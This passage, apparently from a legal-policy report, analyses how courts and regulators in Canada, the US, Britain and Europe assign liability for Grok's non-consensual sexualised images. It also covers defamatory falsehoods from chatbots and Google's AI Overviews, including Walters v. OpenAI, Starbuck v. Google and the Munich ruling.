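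When polls do ask about liability, the answers depend heavily on the wording. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 73% of American voters would hold AI companies liable for harm from their technology. In *Most Internet Users Have Been Fooled by AI-Generated Content Online*, a survey by the commercial website All About Cookies, 72% said the users who post illegal AI content are primarily legally responsible for it, and 16% said the sites where people share it should be liable. The same person could give both majority answers, because a company can be liable without being primarily responsible.

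Respondents also hold platforms less responsible when they have to choose between parties. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) found that only 12% of 1,000 American adults ranked the platform first in responsibility for harmful political content made with AI, while another 32% ranked it second. But *Poll* (Williams, 2024) found that most American voters would hold both individuals and platforms accountable for sexually explicit forgeries. In Britain, 72% of respondents to *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) supported banning platforms that host deepfakes such as non-consensual ones. None of these results fits Grok exactly, because Musk controlled both the company that made the image generator and the company that ran the platform.

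### How much weight common intuitions deserve

Experiments and polls describe what people think, and people can be wrong, but some philosophers and lawyers hold that shared intuitions partly determine which judgements of responsibility are correct. Carro and Lagnado point out that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, a tradition that goes back to Hart and Honoré. Juries also apply standards such as reasonable care, which have no precise definition beyond what a community expects. Lima and colleagues describe a related philosophical view that blame is a social practice through which people show their commitment to certain rules. On that view, people can sensibly blame a machine without feelings or understanding if doing so serves a purpose.

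Intuitions about blame deserve to be taken seriously when they stay the same however researchers ask the question. People consistently blame a user who requests the harm, and in Carro and Lagnado's stories they blamed a careless developer even when the user was malicious. But a user's blame fell from 50 to 28 because the story described one AI system as two parts, and there is little reason to rely on that drop. Intuition also can't establish whether a company could have built a better filter at a reasonable cost. A jury has to learn that from engineers and test results.

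## How courts and regulators have judged sexual content

Courts and regulators have mostly judged sexual images and sexual chat under laws older than generative AI. The three most common kinds of claim each require different evidence.

| Claim | What the claimant or regulator must show | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The company designed the product in a way that made it unreasonably dangerous | Safer designs, their cost, and how rival products behave |
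| Misleading safety claims | The company told consumers something untrue, or left out something important | Dated statements, and tests of the product from the same time |
| Breach of data protection | The company used someone's personal information without a valid basis | Who decided how to use it, consent records, risk assessments |

In the United States, companies may also claim Section 230 immunity for information that someone else provided. A company that trained the model, wrote its instructions and ran its filters can lose any of these cases without anyone finding out which of the three failed.

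### The Canadian findings

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada began investigating X and xAI on 15 January 2026 and published findings on 11 June. The Commissioner found that the companies did not have valid consent from the people in Grok's sexualised images, and that a reasonable person would not think it appropriate to use those people's information this way.

Canadian privacy law protects only personal information. The Commissioner decided that a fake picture qualifies because it appears to be about an identifiable person, even if the body is invented. Using such information requires express consent because sexual images are sensitive and can expose people to blackmail or make them lose a job. People who post a holiday photograph also don't expect a stranger to make a sexual picture from it.

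X and xAI argued that they were not responsible for getting consent. X said that any use of personal information was "initiated and determined by the user", and both companies said that users made the images for personal and artistic purposes. The Commissioner replied that the companies ran the tool as a business and collected the photographs and requests under their own privacy policies. This reply seems right, because a company's service is still commercial when people use it for private purposes.

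On the second question, the Commissioner used something close to the feasible-alternative test. An image generator is a legitimate product, but the companies could have built a less invasive one "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits" by adding strong safeguards before launch. The findings contain no cost figures or tests to support this. However, xAI kept selling image generation after it blocked sexualised images of real people on @Grok in January, which suggests the block was affordable.

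The companies' own risk assessments are the most damaging evidence. X had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, the image model from December 2024, but didn't add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, eight months after that model launched. In the updated assessment, X claimed that the events of December showed how well its emergency procedures worked. The Commissioner rejected this claim.

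xAI's assessment recognised that people could use the system to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, so the company had foreseen this kind of harm. But it rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. One of those was a limit on requests from users who had not logged in, meant to push bad actors towards accounts that xAI could ban. That might work against a few offenders, but xAI had not considered that a large number of users might make such requests. If the former worker who recalled frequent requests to undress people from spring 2025 is right, xAI had the information to correct its rating long before December.

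The Commissioner also criticised the companies for taking from 28 December until 8 January to block the images on @Grok. CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images covers almost exactly this period, an average of roughly 270,000 images a day, though not all of them showed real people.

X claimed it had since cut violations by about half, but this did not persuade the Commissioner because X never gave the total. The only count X gave for Canada was 126 posts removed after users there reported them. xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images on its app and website.

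The Commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards were sufficient, but Canada's privacy law does not let the Commissioner order a suspension. The companies refused, pointing to new measures such as better detection of requests to remove clothing. They agreed to annual outside audits, regular monitoring, and, by mid-December 2026, a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products. The Commissioner concluded that the complaint was well-founded and not yet resolved.

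### Design defect

A product has a design defect if the danger comes from the design itself and not from a mistake in making one copy. California law gives an injured person two ways to prove this. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The other is to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under either test, a ban in the terms of service doesn't by itself defeat the claim, since companies must account for misuse they can foresee.

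An injured person can also claim that the company designed the product negligently. American judges sometimes express negligence as a comparison, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss:

failing to take the precaution is negligent if B < P × L

A federal law on child abuse imagery sets minimum damages of $150,000 per victim. If a court used that figure as the loss from each injury, a $10 million filter would have to prevent at least 67 injuries to be worth its price.

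Three plaintiffs from Tennessee, two of them still minors, make both kinds of claim in the *Class Action Complaint* filed against xAI in California in March 2026. They allege that someone used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of them, including a yearbook picture, into sexual images. One plaintiff knew the perpetrator, who allegedly traded images of her online. Police arrested him in December 2025. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs Grok has sexualised, a group they say includes at least thousands of people. At $150,000 each, even 1,000 victims would be entitled to $150 million.

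The complaint lists safeguards that it calls standard in the industry, such as filtering the training data, testing by outside experts, and checking requests and finished images. It alleges that xAI used none of them. That allegation is too strong, because the complaint quotes an instruction that forbids abuse material, and xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that it already had filters and lists of known abuse images. The plaintiffs could more easily prove that the safeguards were inadequate. Nobody has tested the complaint's allegations yet, and it gives CCDH's sample as 200,000 images when it was 20,000, although this error doesn't change the estimate.

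The clearest safer design the plaintiffs describe is a ban on all sexual images. To support it, they can point to rival products that refused Reuters' requests and still sold well. They don't need to prove their broader claim that a generator able to sexualise adults can never be kept from sexualising children.

Police told the mother of one plaintiff that the perpetrator had used Grok through another app on his phone. The complaint doesn't name the app, but it alleges that the app's maker paid xAI for access and that xAI's servers generated the images, since xAI has not released the model for others to run. If so, xAI itself could have checked each request and image.

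The plaintiffs make this allegation "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but lack direct knowledge. They cite a service for businesses that xAI announced on 28 January 2026. But the perpetrator had made the images by late December, so the announcement can't show how his app reached Grok. Evidence of that could come from xAI's contracts and server logs.

Some of the other claims are harder to prove because, unlike strict liability for a defective design, they require knowledge. The federal law on abuse imagery, for instance, covers companies that "knowingly" produce or distribute it, and probably no employee saw these pictures before the user did. The plaintiffs rely on xAI's marketing of "spicy" content and on earlier warnings, which show that xAI knew of the general risk but don't show that it knew of these particular images.

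No court appears to have decided whether Grok's design is defective. In a separate proposed class action by women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations, the known rulings are procedural. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge let the women keep their names secret. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a judge later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas.

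Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive images Grok has already generated, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, images that the filters failed to block would gradually change the model itself, and xAI could hardly call the resulting properties unavoidable. Proving the allegation would require xAI's training records.

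### What the court decided in *Garcia*

The most useful American ruling on design came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn him into sexual conversations. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of her claims.

Conway held that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The alleged design faults included failing to confirm users' ages and giving them no way to exclude indecent content. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let claims against Google continue, including one that treated it as a component maker, because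 the mother alleged that Google had helped build its technology into the app.

At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to support the claim, so the ruling did not establish that Character.AI was defective. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence.

Design would be harder to separate from expression in Grok's case. A missing age check is plainly design, but xAI could argue that a generated picture is expression. The Tennessee plaintiffs therefore have good reason to focus on testing and filters. The claim against Google may also help them, because it shows that a court may let a case proceed against a company that supplied technology to someone else's app.

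### Misleading safety claims

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and two xAI companies under state consumer protection laws. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first suits by American states over Grok's sexual images. The City of Baltimore had sued earlier under a local consumer protection ordinance (*Complaint*, 2026). According to Insurance Journal (2026), the city's central claim was that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe general-purpose assistant for everyday people.

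Consumer protection suits avoid some of the difficulties of product liability. The state has to compare what the company said with what the product did, but it doesn't have to identify each victim or show how a particular picture was made.

Virginia mainly challenges what X said in January about its new restrictions. On 14 January, X's safety account announced that the @Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that the state calls X's statements "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. Read literally, the announcement covered only the @Grok account, so images from the app don't make it false. Virginia would have to argue that ordinary consumers understood it more broadly, or that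 X misled them by leaving out the app.

There is better evidence that the promise, taken literally, was not kept, since Fontana and colleagues still found sexualised images of real people in @Grok's public conversations in February and March.

According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Oregon also argues that the companies failed to disclose known defects and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. This last claim resembles a design-defect claim and needs similar evidence. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists the safeguards that Oregon says were missing or inadequate, including testing before release, independent evaluation, and monitoring of the tricks that users shared.

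Oregon also cites an 88% rise in the reports that X and xAI sent to the American clearing house for suspected child exploitation, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The rise is weak evidence that Grok made more abuse images, because the reports cover every kind of suspected exploitation on the companies' services. The companies had also begun searching harder for such material on 28 December, which would increase the reports even if abuse stayed constant. It is more telling that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH identified were still publicly accessible in posts on X a week or more later. By then the company only needed to find and remove pictures it was already hosting, which required no prediction.

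Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says in the lawsuit that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Earlier in the year, attorneys general had warned that the ability to create non-consensual images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", as quoted in the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* adds that they recognised the part played by "bad actors" and similar problems on other AI platforms, but thought that Grok "merits special attention". Calling this a feature is fairest if it means only that xAI accepted a known risk to sell a permissive product.

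The company replied that people made this material by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly and that its filters now check every request and every finished image. Much of the evidence from December contradicts the claim about circumvention, since many users succeeded with simple requests. The company also referred to "explicit" images, a narrower category than the swimwear and underwear pictures that caused most of the outcry. It described its filters in the present tense, which doesn't establish what they did last winter.

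The possible penalties depend on what counts as one violation. Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon for up to $25,000. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. If the court counted ten misleading statements, Oregon could collect at most $250,000, a trivial sum for SpaceX. If a Virginia court counted each of 100,000 misled consumers as a violation, the total could reach $250 million. Both states also want orders to change the companies' conduct, which may matter more than the money. The allegations in both cases remain unresolved.

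### Section 230

Section 230 defines the provider of information as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. Immunity under the law therefore depends heavily on who made the harmful content.

A user who sends Grok a photograph of a neighbour provides the photograph and the request, but Grok generates the naked body. Henderson and colleagues doubt that immunity covers newly composed sentences, and those doubts seem at least as strong for new pictures. The company can argue that it offers a neutral tool and that the user chose what to make.

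*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) shows how a court might divide responsibility between a company and its users. The website matched people looking for housemates. It required them to answer questions about their preferences, such as a housemate's sex and whether children would live there, and gave them an open comment box. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the site for what users wrote in the box but not for the questions, because the site had helped create the unlawful content by asking them. The "spicy" preset resembles the questions, since xAI designed it to add something sexual. A typed request is closer to the comment box, except that xAI's model produces the content in response.

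X may have a stronger claim to immunity than xAI. X is an ordinary host when a user makes a picture in another company's app and posts it on X. X might even argue that xAI, a legally separate company, provided the pictures that @Grok posted, though this argument would be awkward because it names xAI as the creator.

Plaintiffs often try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. *Discord and Meta sued as products, not as publishers* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit of this kind over Discord's refusal to check users' ages. The Tennessee plaintiffs also accuse xAI of profiting from sex trafficking, perhaps partly because Congress exempted some trafficking claims from Section 230 in 2018. That claim requires them to prove much more about what xAI knew.

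Section 230 can also bar suits over safety promises. A federal judge in California held that it barred a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while scam apps spread there, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. A Richmond court held that Section 230 did not bar Virginia's consumer protection case against TikTok and let it proceed, the Virginia Attorney General's Office announced in *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok’s Request to Dismiss Case*. Virginia filed its suit over Grok in the same court under the same law, so the TikTok ruling is more relevant to that suit, though it doesn't guarantee the same result. The Google case also differs because other companies had made the scam apps, whereas xAI made Grok.

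### Asato's claim and the wording of the request

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is suing xAI in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Users generated sexualised images of her and a video in which someone drugs her and prepares to assault her. She alleges that the way xAI designed and trained Grok made this possible. The company denies liability in its defence, dated 29 October 2026 (Claims Journal, *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026).

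xAI says it removed the content that broke its rules, including the video. It argues that reasonable people would see the remaining images as "fictitious and implausible", so Asato could not expect privacy in them. English law gives this argument some difficulty. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that private information can deserve protection whether it is true or false. But that case was about claims readers might believe, and xAI can say that nobody learns anything about Asato from an obvious fake. The Canadian Commissioner took the opposite view of fake images, under a different law.

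The company also says that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Under British data protection law, the main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Two parties can decide this together, so xAI may be responsible even if users share in the decision. The law exempts purely personal activities, but not companies that provide the means for them. xAI will therefore probably find it hard to win in London with the argument that failed in Canada, although no judge has ruled on it.

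Asato says the company admits it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". This is her account of the defence and may leave out qualifications. If it is accurate, the company's statement about prompts could be true but omit something important, because it covers what users typed and not what the image generator received.

The company's records could show where a harmful detail came from.

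| Where the detail first appears | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| The user's own words | The user, though the company's system still complied |
| The rewritten request | The company's rewriting software |
| Only the finished picture or video | The model |

If a user asks for a dramatic film scene with Asato and the company's software adds torn clothing to the request, that addition is the company's own, even though no employee chose the words. An expert could test how much the rewriting mattered by generating 100 pictures from the original request and 100 from the rewritten one. If torn clothing appeared in 2 of the first set and 60 of the second, the rewriting would account for nearly all of the torn clothing in the second set.

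Even if the user had explicitly asked for a depiction of an assault, graphic details beyond the request would weaken the company's claim to be a neutral tool. They would also show that its software had elaborated on the request when it could have refused.

Asato wants the court to order permanent technical measures that stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Grok would have to recognise her for these measures to work, which is easier with a well-known politician than with most people. xAI says she is not entitled to such an order.

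In July 2026 xAI sued a man in the United States, alleging that he had misused Grok to create child sexual abuse material. It was one of the first such cases brought by an AI company. The suit fits xAI's view that users are to blame, and if the allegation is true, he deserves to lose. But xAI would have to connect the images to his requests, and the records it used to do that might also show how its filters handled those requests.

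### European proceedings and the new rules on proof

European regulators have focused on whether X assessed the risks before it added Grok's image features. The European Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its own investigation the same month under the Online Safety Act. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate service, because the Act does not cover every chatbot. British rules applied more readily to Grok once it was part of a social network, so the choice of feature affected the legal position as well as the harm. Grok still faced investigations in several countries on 20 November, according to Claims Journal.

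Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, took xAI and X to court. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered the companies to stop Grok from generating images that undress people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay a daily penalty. This was an urgent interim ruling, not a final judgment.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to win compensation for harm from a defective product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it won't help people shown undressed in images that Grok generated last winter. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, but free open-source software supplied outside a business does not.

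The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. This could be nearly impossible for someone who has only the finished picture and can't see the training data, instructions or filters. The Directive helps in several steps:

1. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
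3. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company may try to prove otherwise.

The claimant can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the AI system works. Someone harmed by an edited photograph might show that the product repeatedly made such edits while similar products blocked them. The company would then have to show that its design was not defective or did not cause the harm. The AI Act's new ban on systems without adequate safeguards against intimate images might also count as a mandatory safety rule, but courts have not yet decided this.

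Under the Directive, a claimant can recover for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for an invasion of privacy alone. A woman who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after classmates share a fake image of her could have a claim. If she were humiliated but not ill, she would have to rely on privacy or data protection law, as Asato does.

If a defect and another person's act, such as a user's wrongdoing, together cause harm that the Directive covers, the company is liable to the victim for all of it. The company may then try to recover part of the money from the user under national law.

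## How courts have judged false statements

Under American defamation law, the claimant has to show that a false and damaging statement about them reached at least one other person, and that whoever published it was at fault, which usually depends on what the publisher knew or should have known. Someone who sues over a defective design, by contrast, doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company knew about the harmful output.

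The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to prove *negligence*, which means that the publisher took less care over the facts than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure faces a stricter test and must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Lawyers call this *actual malice*, although it doesn't require spite. The proof must also be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) explains that if the publisher is an organisation, the claimant must show this state of mind in the individuals responsible for the publication.

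When a newspaper accuses a councillor of theft, a lawyer can question the reporter who wrote the sentence and the editor who approved it. A chatbot composes the sentence when a user asks, and perhaps nobody at the company reads it. Any fault must therefore lie in what people did before or after the chatbot wrote the sentence. They may have trained the model carelessly, for instance by rewarding it for guessing, released it knowing that it makes false statements about people, or ignored a complaint.

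### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that after several failed attempts ChatGPT invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found this suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

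Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. The law professor Goldman quotes her order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and its training data ended before the lawsuit began. He had also seen warnings. OpenAI told the court that it displayed one below the text box, which said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

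This ground is narrow because Riehl was an unusual reader, unlike a landlord who looks up an applicant, believes the answer and picks somebody else. A warning that covers every answer also doesn't show which answers are false. Goldman remarks that lawsuits of this kind have no future if general warnings are enough to defeat a claim. The think tank AEI sees an advantage in the ruling because it encourages companies to be open about their products' errors. It does, but a warning costs much less than a remedy, so the ruling might also encourage companies to do no more than warn.

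The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would make mistakes. Cason replied that this rule would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been, whereas negligence depends on reasonable care. Newspapers also know they will sometimes make mistakes. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done, or of how OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce hallucinations as "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this. He could not prove actual malice either, because nothing suggested that anyone at OpenAI knew the answer ChatGPT gave Riehl would probably be false.

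Cason's reasoning seems right, but it leaves the most important factual question open. Although a known tendency to err doesn't by itself show carelessness, a company's failure to use a known remedy might. A claimant today could point out that OpenAI's models have differed tenfold in how often they make false claims in biographies, or that having a model compare two of its answers cut errors by about two thirds in three products. Those results date from 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have done in 2023. Goldman adds that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard by which courts judge it.

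The third ground was damages. Walters admitted he had suffered none, and he could not recover punitive damages because he had not requested a retraction.

### Claims that judges have let proceed

In 2026 two American judges refused to dismiss similar lawsuits against Google. As in *Garcia*, they took the allegations as true and decided no facts. Walters's suit against OpenAI also survived a motion to dismiss. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that Judge Cason denied the motion in January 2024, in a single page with little explanation. Walters lost the case 16 months later.

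Adams let Robby Starbuck's claim against Google proceed on 24 July. Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI products made between August and October 2025. Nine concern sexual assault or other sexual misconduct, and four concern the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true. It argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements, had not shown actual malice and had not described any damage, and that its warnings would have kept readers from relying on the statements.

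Adams relied heavily on Delaware's low threshold, under which a claim survives if success is possible, even if improbable. Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about output from Google's AI, and that the chatbot's output gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received falsehoods about him. Adams could not assume at this stage that the figure was wrong, though there is little reason to think a chatbot would have access to it. She set the warnings aside because she had no evidence of their wording or of who had seen them. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a particular recipient believed the statement, so disbelief like Riehl's would matter less there. Starbuck's account of his emotional distress was enough on damages.

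Starbuck's strongest argument for actual malice is that he had already complained. He posted about the problem on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came later. Adams thought it possible that the letters listed the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing. She had not seen the letters, so Starbuck still has to prove each of these points. She also gave some weight to his allegation that the AI invented sources and, for now, to the chatbot's accusations against Google. She did not decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for this motion that it can.

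Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely placed him at the Capitol riot, but he later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The same falsehood from two companies makes a deliberate plan at Google less likely. Both systems may have generated text typical of articles about activists like him, and news reports of the Meta lawsuit linking his name to the riot may have contributed to the error. Neither explanation would excuse a company for ignoring a specific correction it had received.

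The other case concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from a small news site, describes a claim by James Keene, an author who says he used to be an FBI operative. He alleges that in May 2025 Google, citing Wikipedia, stated that he was serving a life sentence, and that it later said the sentence was for murdering three women. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in northern Illinois, let part of the case proceed. Google had pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes", but Durkin found that the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared. As a limited public figure, Keene must prove actual malice.

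Google has also argued in Keene's case that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This argument goes much further than Cason's, which concerned one well-informed journalist with good reasons for doubt.

A lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, could be a better test of reasonable care. It sued Google in March 2025 after Gemini invented an attorney general's lawsuit against the company, as PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* mentions. If the court treats the company as a private claimant, the company may have to prove only negligence. It would also avoid Walters's difficulty over damages if it can show that it lost customers.

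### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In a judgment of 28 May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), considered two related publishing companies' objection to a Google AI Overview. The overview appeared when someone searched for their name with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete suggested. It began with "Yes", described the business as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and gave readers advice on what to do about it. It also connected the publishers with other companies. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that no such connection existed, and none of the pages Google cited contained that claim.

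Google objected that its search engine only displays other people's information automatically, so it should be liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. It also argued that users know they must check AI-generated text and can do so through the links.

The judges held that the Overview was Google's own statement. It answered the question in its own words and headings, and it included claims that appeared in none of the sources. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it. Under the German rules on injunctions, a person who directly causes such a violation must stop it even if they were not at fault. The court therefore did not have to consider why the system had confused the companies or how hard Google had tried to prevent such errors.

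The links did not help Google either. A newspaper is liable for a false headline even if readers could learn the truth by turning the page, and the court applied the same reasoning to a summary that makes sense by itself. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. This is also a good reply to Google's argument in Keene's case, because a company that offers answers to save people time cannot credibly claim that nobody takes them as fact.

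The court also noted that the publishers could not sue the cited websites, which had never made the claims. If Google were not responsible either, the publishers might have had nobody to sue.

The judges counted free speech in Google's favor, but gave it less weight than usual because an algorithm produced the text and it expressed nobody's convictions. In an American court, the same fact tends to help the company, since malice is hard to prove when no employee believed the sentence or had even read it.

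The preliminary injunction forbids Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said in June that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that Google planned to appeal. *Germany*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, lists the injunction as in force from 28 May.

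Other German courts have been more cautious. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court refused an injunction to plastic surgeons because the Overview they challenged was not false when read in full. The court accepted, however, that Google could be liable for a false Overview. On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trademark claim over Overviews that mentioned cheaper imitations. The court saw the Overviews as a way of presenting search results, not as Google's own advertising. The law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the Overview text in the Berlin case largely stayed within its sources, so the ruling doesn't necessarily contradict the Munich ruling.

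Another firm's commentary, Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), is more critical of the Munich judges. Search engines have long processed information automatically, and the firm questions whether putting the results into sentences should make them the search company's own words. The objection has some force for a faithful summary but little for an accusation that appears in none of the sources.

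### One error under both approaches

Suppose a search engine's AI summary states that a town councillor resigned over missing funds. The summary has combined an article about the councillor with one about someone elsewhere with the same name, who did resign. A charity believes the summary and drops the councillor as its treasurer.

In an American court that followed Cason, the councillor would have two advantages over Walters, since the reader believed the statement and it did real damage. But American law treats elected officials like public figures when the statement concerns their conduct in office, so the councillor would have to prove actual malice. The councillor could not do that, because nobody at the company had heard of the accusation, and would probably lose.

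If the same thing happened to an accountant with no public role, the question would be whether the company was negligent. Suppose one summary in a million contains a serious falsehood about someone, and each falsehood causes an average loss of $20,000. The expected loss is then 2 cents per summary. A program that compared each summary with its sources and caught half of these errors would prevent a loss of 1 cent per summary. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. By that test, leaving the program out would be negligent if it cost a tenth of a cent per summary to run. The accountant would need an expert to establish these figures, and the company would hold much of the data.

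The Munich court would ask whether the summary was the company's own statement and whether it was false. Neither article had made the accusation against the councillor or the accountant, so both could probably get an injunction. Whether the error came from the training, the search or a bad guess would not matter. But an injunction doesn't compensate anyone for a lost position. German law generally requires at least negligence for damages, so if either of them asked for money, the court would also have to consider whether the company had taken enough care. The two approaches therefore differ partly because the claimants wanted different remedies.

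| Version of the error | Cason's approach | The Munich approach |
|---|---|---|
| The summary confuses two people, and nobody has complained | The councillor probably loses, and the accountant must prove negligence | An injunction is likely, though the court left open whether a complaint must come first |
| The same falsehood appears again after a clear complaint | Actual malice becomes much easier to prove | An injunction is likely, with fines if the company then violates it |
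| The summary faithfully repeats a newspaper's mistake and links to it | The newspaper is the more obvious defendant, and Section 230 might protect the company | The summary is closer to an ordinary search result, so the company may be liable only after notice |

The third version shows that the cause of an error still matters a little in Munich, because the court has to know whether the falsehood came from outside. Otherwise the court gives a company no credit for taking care, although a careless company will face more injunctions. Cason's approach rewards care, but a person defamed by a careful company gets nothing.

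### After a complaint

A good complaint gives the company the name of the person accused, the accusation and the evidence against that accusation. The company can then foresee this particular falsehood, not just errors in general, so its blame for the next occurrence is much higher under Chockler and Halpern's definition. How the company responds to the complaint is a developer choice, even though the tendency to make things up may still be a property of the model.

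Removing one falsehood from a model is hard because its parameters contain no sentence that an engineer could find and delete. The model may also repeat the accusation in other words when someone asks a slightly different question. According to SKW Schwarz, the Munich judges treated this difficulty as a reason to grant the injunction. They reasoned that it was not enough for Google to switch off the particular answer, because the system is a "black box" and similar claims could therefore appear again at any time.

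The company can also change the product without changing the model, by blocking the accusation with an output filter, supplying the correct facts whenever someone asks about the person, or showing no AI summary for that name. The Munich publishers complained on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later still produced similar claims. By the time of the judgment, the Overview included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts, so Google's product was evidently able to make the distinction. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning.

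If companies acted on every complaint without checking it, they would remove some true statements, because people complain about those too. PPC Land notes that German businesses have systematically used EU complaint procedures to remove online reviews. A company therefore needs some time and evidence to assess a complaint. The Munich court thought Google could at least compare an Overview with the pages it was based on, and refused to limit this duty to obvious violations. Grünecker suspects this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement it is. The comparison is harder for a chatbot that answers without searching the web, because there is no list of sources to check.

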